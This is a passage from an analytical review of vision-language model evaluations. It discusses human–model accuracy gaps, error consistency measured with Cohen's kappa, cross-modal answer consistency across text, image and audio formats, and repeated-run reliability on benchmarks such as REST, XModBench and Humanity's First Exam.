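The gap between human and model accuracy narrowed by 31.9 points in the 18 months from GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Pro, about six times the gain GPT-5-mini got from greater reasoning effort. This may understate the progress, because GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro ran at low effort to save money. If the best score kept rising at the same rate, it would reach the human score around the start of 2027. The projection could easily be wrong, because it rests on two models from different companies, and the later GPT-5.2 scored lower than Gemini 3 Pro.

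Progress has also been very uneven across tasks, which the overall score doesn't show. Between GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, the gap shrank from 74.5 points to 4 on geolocation, but only from 76.6 to 72.6 on spotting differences. Newer models have learned a great deal about what places look like, which helps with geolocation but not with comparing two nearly identical pictures.

The scoring may account for part of the remaining gap on spotting differences. A model has to draw a box around each difference, and a box counts only if its overlap with the correct box is more than half of the total area the two cover. If a model finds the right object but makes the box 50% too wide and 50% too tall, the overlap is 44% of that area and the box doesn't count. A low score can therefore mean that the model missed the differences or that it found them but drew the boxes badly.

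## Whether people and models miss the same questions

A model that scores as well as people on a benchmark may still fail on different questions. If a person and a model each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, the gap is zero whether they miss the same 20 questions or two separate sets of 20. Equal scores alone therefore don't show that the model sees the way people do. A person who checks the model's answers will also catch more of its mistakes if the two tend to miss different questions.

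### Agreement beyond chance

Two test-takers agree on a question, in the sense used here, if both get it right or both get it wrong. If two people who each score 80% make independent errors, both are right on 64% of questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). They therefore agree on 68% of questions by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far the actual agreement exceeds that figure:

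κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The table shows kappa for two 80% scorers on 100 questions.

| Questions both miss | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68% | 0 |
| 12 | 84% | 0.50 |
| 20 | 100% | 1 |

Researchers in medicine and the social sciences had long used kappa to compare people's ratings. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied it to the errors of people and vision models and called the result "error consistency". Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, explained that two equally accurate test-takers would have a kappa of 0.5 if one copied half of the other's results, right or wrong, and produced the rest independently.

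Kappa is harder to interpret when accuracies differ. If people get 80 of 100 questions right and a model gets 95, they can share at most five misses. They would then agree on 85 questions, against 77 expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.35. A model with a perfect score always has a kappa of zero. A low kappa for a model that is far ahead of people may therefore reflect only its higher accuracy. Klein and colleagues recommend using questions that people get right about half the time, which removes this problem.

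Estimating kappa precisely also takes many questions. In Klein and colleagues' simulations, the 95% interval around a true kappa of 0.5 was still about 0.2 wide with 400 questions.

### Shared difficulty and shared mechanisms

Kappa can be above zero just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two solvers always answer the easy half of a test correctly, and each independently has a 60% chance of answering each hard question correctly. Both score 80% and they agree on 76% of questions, so kappa is 0.25. They find the same questions hard, perhaps for different reasons. A blurred photograph, for example, makes a question harder for almost any method.

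Errors in the answer key have a similar effect. If two solvers each give the true answer to 90% of two-option questions, with independent errors, kappa should be zero. If the key is wrong on 5% of the questions, kappa rises to 0.25, because both solvers are marked wrong when they answer those questions correctly.

Even a kappa of 1 would not prove that two solvers work the same way. Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, and give the example of two sorting programs that use different algorithms but always produce the same sorted list. A low kappa does not always mean that the strategies differ either, since kappa can be near zero when one solver makes almost no errors.

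### From image classifiers to VLMs

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 image classifiers, older networks that name the object in a picture but can't answer questions about it. On line drawings, and on pictures of one object with the texture of another, kappa between people and classifiers was close to zero. Although their designs differed, the classifiers agreed with one another more than people did.

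Later results show more overlap. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark for models trained on web-scale data, reports kappas between 0.15 and 0.45. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed published results for 52 models, the difference between people and models remained, but many of the differences between models were too small to distinguish from chance.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models, including recent commercial ones, on 80 silhouettes and compared their answers with those of ten people from an earlier experiment. Thirty-four models were more accurate than people, but only four of these, led by Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with people's errors as much as people agreed with one another's. The other 30 reached a median of 78% of that level. The exact count of four is uncertain because higher accuracy can lower kappa and 80 images is a small sample, but the results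 show that at least some models can be more accurate than people and still miss many of the same images.

### Which viewers VLMs resemble

HumanVQA allows a finer comparison because each of its 960 questions has answers from people in four viewing conditions. For each condition, Kang and colleagues counted the questions that a model got right and the majority of people got wrong, or the reverse. They divided this count by the number expected if the model had the same accuracy but made its errors at random. This disagreement ratio is roughly 1 − κ, so a value of 1 means that errors overlap as much as chance predicts, and lower values mean more shared errors.

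If SigLIP's errors were random, for example, it would disagree on about 430 questions with people who had a glimpse. It actually disagreed on about 370, for a ratio of 0.87. SigLIP is one of the study's six dual encoders, which process the image and the question separately, unlike the 14 VLMs. The table shows the viewing condition in which each model had its lowest ratio.

| Closest human condition | Dual encoders | VLMs |
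|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 5 | 2 |
| Cued glimpse | 1 | 1 |
| Free viewing | 0 | 3 |
| Guided search | 0 | 8 |

This pattern may arise because dual encoders can't use the question to decide what to look for, and so miss the same details as people who had no time to search. But every dual encoder was also less accurate than every VLM, and a weak model may resemble people who had only a glimpse just because both miss many questions.

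Kang and colleagues tested this by shuffling each model's correct answers among questions that people found about equally hard. This preserves the model's accuracy and the effect of shared difficulty, but removes any closer match. Nine of the 14 VLMs, including all the strongest, resembled guided search more than their shuffled versions did. Only one dual encoder, CoCa, resembled a glimpse more than its shuffled versions did. For the other five, accuracy and shared difficulty are enough to explain the match.

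In a second test, the team paired each of four VLMs with each of four dual encoders. For each pair, they removed questions that only the VLM got right until the two scores were within a point of each other. Guided search was then the closest match for the VLM in only 6 of the 16 pairs, and for the dual encoder in none. Part of the VLMs' resemblance to guided search therefore comes from their higher accuracy.

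A third test checked whether the models were relying on clues in the wording. Without the image, they scored 49% to 60%, and their errors did not match any particular viewing condition. The difference between the two groups of models remained on the questions that each model missed without the image.

The matches for individual models are much less certain. Only five of the 20 appeared in at least 80% of resampled sets of questions, and the number of VLMs closest to guided search ranged from four to eleven, depending on how the team treated ties and measured agreement. The difference between the groups is better supported, because when the team reassigned the group labels in all 495 possible ways that kept related models together, no other assignment separated the groups as much as the real one. The evidence suggests that the stronger VLMs tend to miss the same questions as people who looked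 at their own pace, but it doesn't settle whether they more closely match people who had read the question first or people who hadn't.

The overlap is also modest. The highest kappas between a model and the majority of participants were about 0.4, compared with 0.63 between the average participant in guided search and the majority of the other participants.

Kang and colleagues stress that their results are not evidence that people and models share a mechanism. When they cut the number of visual tokens for Qwen2.5-7B from 1,280 to 16, the human viewing condition it matched most closely changed from guided search to free viewing. The model may have lost the detail it needed to use the question, but its accuracy also fell, and that alone could have changed the match. Asking models to predict the answers of people in a given viewing condition changed 9% to 60% of the models' answers but did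 not bring them closer to those people's answers.

### Questions that people miss and models get right

Of the questions that the 11 most accurate VLMs got right and the guided-search majority missed, 76% came from V\*, MME-RealWorld and RealWorldQA, which supplied only 30% of the test. All 11 VLMs correctly answered 18 questions that at least half of the guided-search participants missed, and nine of those were from V\*. This fits the earlier suggestion that many targets in the V\* photographs were too small for participants to see without zooming.

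Some questions are also on this list by chance, since the typical question had only six human answers per condition. If a target were invisible and six people guessed between two options, there would be about a one-in-three chance that fewer than half of them were right. Chance also makes it hard to interpret the finding that people did 18 points worse on these questions under guided search than after a glimpse. The questions were selected because people missed them under guided search, so that condition looks worse than it would with new participants.

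The models' misses were more scattered. For each of 518 questions, at least 85% of guided-search participants answered correctly. All 11 VLMs also answered 261 of these correctly, and only two were missed by nine or more models. These older benchmarks therefore contain few questions that are easy for people and hard for nearly all good models, whereas ActiveVision consists mostly of such questions.

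Gemini 3.8 Flash's results show that a large lead in accuracy can coexist with shared errors. The model missed about 62 questions, and people got 28 of those right, so both missed about 34. If their errors were independent, they would have shared at most seven. Some of the 34 probably have wrong answer keys, so the keys are worth checking before treating the questions as hard.

### Response times on SpinBench

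Response time is another measure of difficulty, and it varies even among questions that nearly everyone answers correctly. *SPINBENCH* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) tested spatial reasoning, such as how a scene would look from behind. People scored 91.2%, and the best of 43 models, GPT-5, scored 78.5%. Across 51 question types, average model accuracy tended to be lower on those that took people longer (correlation −0.54).

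With a correlation of that size, response time accounts for about 29% of the variation in model accuracy. Some of the correlation may come from the format, since questions with more pictures and answer options take longer to read and are harder to guess. The rest is good evidence that the same questions are hard for people and models, but the reasons can differ. People can be slow because they are rotating an object in their heads, while a model fails because it misread the picture.

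The correlation also hides cases where people and models have opposite strengths. One task shows a person before and after turning and asks which way they turned. After correction for chance, people scored 0.61 when the question was about the person's own left and right, and 0.25 when it was about the viewer's. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.66 and 0.94. It evidently answered from the viewer's perspective even when the question asked for the other one. (SpinBench calls these scores "Cohen's kappa", but they measure agreement with the answer key, not with people's errors.)

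Averaging over many models can make the overlap between people's and models' mistakes look larger than it is for any one model. *FriendBench* (2026) tests whether people and models can tell friends from strangers. When the input was audio or video, the pairs that people found hard were also hard for models on average. When the comparison used only the best model for each type of input, this relationship remained robust only for video.

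### Comparing models with children

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared VLMs with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six tasks cover vocabulary, sentence understanding, maths, pattern puzzles, mental rotation and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Children saw different questions depending on their ability, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how hard each question was.

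The tasks that were hard for larger models were more like those that were hard for children, but even the commercial models matched children less closely than two random halves of the children matched each other. Within a task, the correlations between how hard each question was for children and for models were mostly positive but small. Children were relatively better at addition and models at fractions. Rotating flat shapes was easier than rotating 3D ones for children but harder for models.

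*M3Kang* (Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida et al., 2026) similarly found that models' accuracy on school maths contest problems did not follow the grade level the problems were written for.

Tan and colleagues also compared which wrong answers children and models chose, which kappa does not measure. They ran each model at least ten times per question and measured how much its distribution of answers differed from that of children at a given ability level. On maths, sentence understanding and questions about beliefs, the smallest models answered most like the least able children, and larger models answered most like more able children.

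Small models may resemble less able children partly because both give scattered answers, so the resemblance doesn't necessarily mean that the models share young children's misconceptions. The study's measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, heavily penalizes a model that never picks an option some children pick. Suppose 70% of children choose the right answer and 10% choose each of three wrong ones. With the study's settings, a model that guesses at random has a divergence of about 0.4 from these children, while a model that is always right has one of about 7.

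The results also make it hard to assign a model a developmental age, though the BabyVision comparison with six-year-olds might suggest one. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every maths question in the item-level comparison correctly but did about as well as guessing on mental rotation.

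## What the gap says about consistent multimodal alignment

A large and lasting gap is easy to read as a sign that models do not properly connect what they see with what they read. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. People score well on a set of questions about images.
2. Models score much lower on the same questions.
3. The shortfall remains in larger and newer models.
4. A model that handled the same content alike as image and as text would not fall so far short.
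5. Models therefore lack consistent multimodal alignment.

The first three steps are findings that hold on only some benchmarks. GPT-5.5 trails people by 85 points on ActiveVision, but models lead the best experts on MMMU. On VisReason, the gap has nearly closed for geolocation but has barely changed for spotting differences.

Step 4 is an assumption, and it fails when a model can't work out the answer in either format. A model that wrongly picks the train to Leeds from both a photographed departure board and a typed copy is less accurate than people, but it is consistent. People don't always perform equally well across formats either. They find an ARC puzzle much harder as rows of numbers than as coloured grids. Closing the gap doesn't establish consistency, because a model can match people on photographs and still answer typed versions of the same questions differently.

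### What two accuracy scores can show

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly when they come as text and 80% when the same questions come as images. Its errors may fall on the same questions or on different ones, as they may for a person and a model with equal scores. Its answers could therefore differ between formats on anywhere from 0% of the questions, if it also repeats the same wrong answers, to 40%, if it never misses the same question in both formats. If the errors are independent, it answers 32% of the questions correctly in only one format.

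If a model's accuracy is *t* from text and *i* from images, and both are at least 50%, the share of questions it gets right in only one format is between |*t* − *i*| and (1 − *t*) + (1 − *i*). These bounds are most informative when the two accuracies are far apart or both close to 100%. A model that scores 90% from text and 50% from images must get at least 40% of the questions right in only one format, while one that scores 98% from both can do so on at most 4%. In other cases, researchers have to compare the answers question by question. Most of the benchmarks with large human–model gaps have no text version, so researchers can't calculate even these bounds for them.

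### The same question as text, image and mix

*Same Content, Different Answers* (Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison directly with REST, a benchmark that gives a model each question as typed text, as a picture of that text, and as a mix of the two. In the mixed version of a multiple-choice question, for example, the question is a picture and the answer options are typed.

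The questions come from four sources. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, AI2-ARC (unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles) has school science questions, and GSM-Symbolic has maths word problems with free-form answers. SOEBench has 150 new systems of equations that no model could have seen in training.

REST has two main measures:

- **Consistency score:** the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer in all three formats, whether right or wrong.
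- **Failure rate:** among the questions that the model gets right in at least one format, the share that it does not get right in all three.

The table shows seven of the 15 models. The last column is for REST+, a harder version that compares the typed question with ten pictures of it in different fonts, resolutions and colours.

| Model | REST consistency | REST failure rate | REST+ consistency |
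|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% | 8.7% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3% | 8.9% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7% | 13.6% | 69.4% |
| InternVL3-14B | 78.4% | 19.6% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 26.0% | 61.2% |
| Phi-4 | 14.9% | 82.3% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 6.6% | 98.0% | 5.8% |

A model can have similar accuracy across formats and still often change its answer when the format changes. On SOEBench, Mistral-Small scored 60.7% from text, 62.0% from the mix and 62.0% from images, yet it gave the same answer in all three formats on only 41.3% of the puzzles. Phi-4 solved 85.9% of the GSM-Symbolic problems in at least one format but 36.7% in all of them, so it solved about half of the problems in some formats but not others.

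The lowest consistency scores are harder to interpret. On four-option questions, three random guesses would all match about 6% of the time, but DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny's answers to MMLU matched only 2.3% of the time. The model may often have answered in a form that the scoring program did not accept. On GSM-Symbolic, its consistency score was 20.3% although it solved fewer than 1% of the problems from images, so nearly all of its matching answers were wrong.

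All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and most are small. The commercial ones ran with their built-in reasoning off or at its lowest setting, though the prompts asked every model to work step by step. Two larger open models, with 72 and 78 billion parameters, were only slightly more consistent than the smaller ones. The results don't show how consistent the best models of late 2026 are.

### Ruling out misread text

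A model that misreads a picture of a question will answer it differently. To prevent misreading, van Sprang and colleagues left out long questions and ones with mathematical typesetting, and used large black letters on white. They also asked each model to transcribe every picture, and the scores in the table count only questions where the model got every letter and digit right.

This filter hardly mattered on REST, where GPT-5-mini's consistency score was 90.7% with or without it. SOEBench's pictures contain only digits, five letters and basic operators. Eleven of the 15 models transcribed every puzzle correctly, but many were still inconsistent.

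The filter mattered much more on REST+, where some pictures were low-resolution. Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed 94.3% of the questions perfectly at the highest resolution and 57.4% at the lowest. Leaving out the misread questions raised its consistency score from 45.8% to 65.7%, a gap of about 20 points that would otherwise have looked like a difference in reasoning.

A separate transcription doesn't prove that the model used what it had read when it solved the problem. In another test, models therefore transcribed the picture and solved the problem in one response. If the only difficulty were reading the text in the picture, this should have helped fairly generally. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's image accuracy by 10.1 points on SOEBench but lowered it by 3.5 on MMLU. GPT-5-mini gained about a point on each of the four sources, while DeepSeek-VL2-Small lost 13 points on MMLU.

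Most models did better with text than with images on the three older sources. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, scored 84.4% on MMLU from text and 77.0% from images. But these questions have long been available as text, so some models may have seen them in training. On the new SOEBench puzzles, nine models did better with text and six with images. This split weakens the evidence for Van Sprang and colleagues' conclusion that models are inherently better with text.

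REST also lacks a comparison that would show how much of the disagreement comes from pictures. Each question has only one typed version, and a model might change its answer almost as often between two typed wordings as between the typed version and the others. REST+ shows how such small instabilities can add up. GPT-5-mini gave matching answers to the three versions of 85.8% of the MMLU questions. If each version beyond the first had the same independent chance of matching, only 47% of questions would have matching answers across eleven versions. The actual figure was 67.6%, so the changes fall repeatedly on the same questions, but part of the drop from REST to REST+ comes from requiring more answers to match.

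Reading a sentence in an image tests only a narrow part of vision. Van Sprang and colleagues report that models were also inconsistent on chess positions, which suggests that the problem extends beyond printed words. Tests of this kind are limited because a photograph usually has no exact equivalent in text.

### Six directions among text, images and sound

*XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added sound and also tested people. Each of its 10,220 items has six versions, in which the question is about content in one format and the four answer options are in another. In one item, a silent video shows a tennis player hitting a ball three times, and the solver picks the recording with three hits or the text "3 times", depending on the version.

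The best model they tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Question content → answer options | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision → text | 95.6% | 88.6% | 7.0 |
| Text → vision | 91.8% | 79.8% | 12.0 |
| Audio → text | 92.4% | 71.0% | 21.4 |
| Vision → audio | 86.4% | 60.8% | 25.6 |
| Text → audio | 91.1% | 64.4% | 26.7 |
| Audio → vision | 91.5% | 58.9% | 32.6 |
| Average | 91.5% | 70.6% | 20.9 |

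The model's accuracy varies by almost 30 points across the six directions (standard deviation 11.7), while human accuracy varies by 9 points (standard deviation 3.0). Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, since scores in the nineties have little room to vary.

XModBench compares accuracies and does not report item-by-item agreement, but the bounds above still apply because the six versions share the same content. The model must have answered at least 29.7% of the items correctly in either its best or its worst direction but not both. For the two directions that involve only text and vision, the share answered correctly in just one is between 8.8% and 31.6%.

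Those two directions differ in workload as well as format, because the solver has to study one image or video with text options and four with visual options. People also did 3.8 points better with text options, so some of the model's 8.8-point difference probably reflects the extra work.

Most of the variation comes from sound. In otherwise matching versions, replacing text with audio lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 24 points on average, while replacing text with an image or video lowered it by about 8. On the perception items that involved only text and vision, it scored over 97% in both directions, ahead of people. Those scores mean it could have been right in only one direction on at most 5% of the items. The 20.9-point average gap therefore mainly reflects how the model handles sound. The model may not recognize what is in the recordings well enough, which would lower its score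 even if it had no trouble connecting formats.

### What internal representations show

Consistency tests compare a model's answers, while other studies examine its internal representations, the long lists of numbers (vectors) into which it turns its input. If a model represents a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" very differently, that might explain why its answers differ between image and text.

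Van Sprang and colleagues tested this idea on the open models from REST. They gave each model photographs of 1,000 labelled objects and the labels as text, then measured how often the label whose internal representation was most similar to the photograph's was the right one. Models that matched more photographs to their labels also gave more consistent answers on REST. This is a correlation across a small group of models, and a generally better model would probably do well on both. The paper does not establish whether making the representations more similar would make the answers more consistent.

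Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, changed the representations directly. They gave three open models items from XModBench, once as sound and once as an image, with the same answer options. They looked for two patterns in a model's representations just before it chose a letter from A to D. One pattern showed which letter the model would choose. The other, which required both versions of the item, indicated whether the two answers would differ.

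Shifting the numbers along the first pattern changed 83% to 100% of the answers at the largest strength. Shifting them along the second had no more effect than shifting them in a random direction. The second pattern best predicts disagreement, but it seems to do little to cause it and may only mark items that are difficult or ambiguous.

They then took items on which the sound and image versions had produced the same answer. Shifting the answer pattern for only one version made the answers differ on 77% to 100% of the items, compared with only 5% to 25% when they applied the same shift to both.

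This is causal evidence that separating the two answer representations is enough to produce disagreement. That claim is limited and unsurprising, because those representations largely determine the answer. The experiment doesn't show what separates them when nobody intervenes. The cause could still occur much earlier, for instance when the model misrecognizes a sound. The experiment also compared sound with images, so it provides little direct evidence about images and text. For the REST correlation, it most clearly shows that a representation can predict inconsistent answers without producing them.

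Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that vision and language representations will not align however large models become, because pictures and words carry different information. In one pair of captioned photographs, the images had a similarity of 0.96 and the captions 0.44, where 1 means identical in direction. In another pair, the captions had a similarity of 0.97 and the images −0.06.

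Gideoni and colleagues also tested analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Given the first three terms, text models ranked the right fourth term among the top ten more than 75% of the time. Vision models, working from pictures of the same concepts, did so less than 45% of the time. They prove that a linear map, the simplest way to translate one set of vectors into another, can exist only if every such relation in the first set also holds in the second. They conclude that no linear map connects the text models' vectors to the vision models' vectors.

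However, that theorem rules out a map from words to pictures when a relation holds for words but fails for pictures. The adapter in a typical VLM maps in the opposite direction, from pictures to words, so the missing visual analogies do not show that it must fail. A model can also give consistent answers without having matching representations of the picture and the text. For example, a photograph of a departure board contains reflections and scratches that a typed copy leaves out, but the model's answer need not depend on them, and it can give the right train in both cases.

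Their training experiment tested causation by removing concepts from the paired images and text used to train a model. They built a LLaVA-style model with 7 billion parameters from a vision component trained only on images and a separate language component. Both components already represented the test concepts, such as pizza and umbrella. After training on the full paired data, the model named these concepts in 87.3% of test images. When the researchers removed the concepts from that data, the figure fell to 21.5%. One model trained without pizza examples described a pizza as a large, round pie with a crust, so it had evidently detected many of the pizza's visual features but failed to connect them with the word.

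Missing paired examples can thus cause failures even when both components represent the concept. This may not explain the gaps on current benchmarks, because frontier models train on far more paired data, which is unlikely to lack objects such as ropes and shelves.

The evidence on existing failures is correlational. Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different vision components. Versions whose vision component was more similar to the language component scored higher on Winoground, MMVP and two other tests of simple visual failures. On two reasoning tests, the correlation was close to zero. They take this as evidence that the better-aligned components were not just better in general, but if all 37 models scored near chance on the reasoning tests, the correlation would be close to zero anyway. The study did not test whether repairing the misalignment would remove the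 failures.

### Right once or right every time

A model can also give inconsistent answers when the format stays the same. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured repeated-run reliability, the ability to answer correctly in all of several runs, on questions that most people find easy. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them.

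Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 prompts in families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best of 18 models were right in 96% to 98% of single attempts. They averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%, on family pass⁴, which measures whether a model succeeds consistently across repeated runs and all the variations. All five scored 100% on the matching measure of whether a model can succeed at least once.

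The published scores fit a rule in which family pass⁴ requires four correct runs on each of a family's four prompts, or 16 correct answers in total. The lowest-scoring of the five models was wrong on about 4% of single attempts but failed 19.5% of the families. If the measure required only one correct answer per prompt, that model could have failed at most about 16% of the families, or 18% after allowing for rounding, so the measure must require more.

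If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The actual average is much higher, so the mistakes cluster in certain families. Under the same rule, a top model would get about 13 of the 16 answers right in a typical family that it fails, so it can usually answer such questions, but not reliably.

People would also lose points under this rule. Someone who answers 99% of such questions correctly, with independent errors, would get all 16 right 85% of the time. Without a human score for the same number of repeated answers, the 85.8% doesn't establish a 14-point gap with people.

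Kelly and colleagues kept an original question in the benchmark only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This is a mild filter for a benchmark built from model failures. A question that every model answers correctly 98% of the time would still have a one-in-three chance of producing an error in those 20 attempts. Still, because the scores come from questions that had already produced errors, the error rate on simple questions in general is probably lower.

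Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the models. This share alone does not show that models are worst at perception, because a category with many prompts will produce many errors even if it is no harder than the others. A more informative result is that longer reasoning helped far less on perception than on text and symbolic tasks, much as it did on ActiveVision.

Humanity's First Exam does not present the same content in two formats, so it doesn't measure cross-modal consistency. It does show why studies of consistency need repeated runs. A model with an independent 80% chance of answering any question correctly would be right in only one of two identical runs on 32% of the questions. Independent errors on text and image versions would produce the same figure, even though identical runs involve no change of format.

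### Telling the explanations apart

A low score on images can have several causes that a single accuracy figure does not distinguish. Shrinking an image can remove a necessary detail, or the vision encoder may fail to pass it on. The model may draw the wrong conclusion from the right facts, or answer correctly on only some runs. It may also be able to extract the facts from an image, and to reason from them as text, but fail to do both when it works directly from the image.

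Asking the same question in several forms can separate these causes. Suppose a researcher asks a model the departure-board question ten times in each of four forms: a typed copy of the board, the original photograph, an enlarged photograph, and the model's own transcription of the original photograph, without the photograph itself. The table gives invented counts of correct answers that would favour each explanation.

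| Explanation | Typed copy | Photograph | Enlarged photograph | Own transcription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost detail | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Weak visual encoding | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Weak inference | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unreliable sampling | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Facts not used when they come from an image | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Real models would show a mix of these patterns. Testing a second typed copy with different wording would show how much any change to the prompt affects the results.

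Weak inference and unreliable sampling lower the score regardless of format. In the other three cases, the model's answers differ between the text and the photograph. Whether all three count as poor multimodal alignment depends on how strictly one defines "the same content". If shrinking the image blurs the digits on the board together, the model never receives the content of the typed copy, and a larger image would fix the problem. Only the last row describes a model that has the same facts available in both formats but fails to use them in one.

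Each explanation has support on some task. The gains from enlarged crops on ZoomGain point to lost detail, the gains from retraining only the vision encoder on hidden words point to weak encoding, and o3's failures on MathLens problems given as text point to weak inference. REST's correctly transcribed questions and MathLens's joint failures are the most direct evidence that models can have the facts and not use them. Unstable answers may explain some of the cases in both studies, however.

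Comparing a model's answers on an image and on a typed copy of it is hardest where the gap between people and models is largest. On ActiveVision, a typed copy of a tangle of ropes would have to be something like a list of coordinates, which a program could follow easily but a person could hardly use. If a model solved the list but failed on the picture, the cause might be poor vision, or the list might be an easier problem for a computer. Researchers can still enlarge the image to see whether the model lacks detail, retrain the encoder to see whether it encodes detail badly, or repeat the question to see whether it answers unreliably. These tests would not show whether the model treats images and text consistently.
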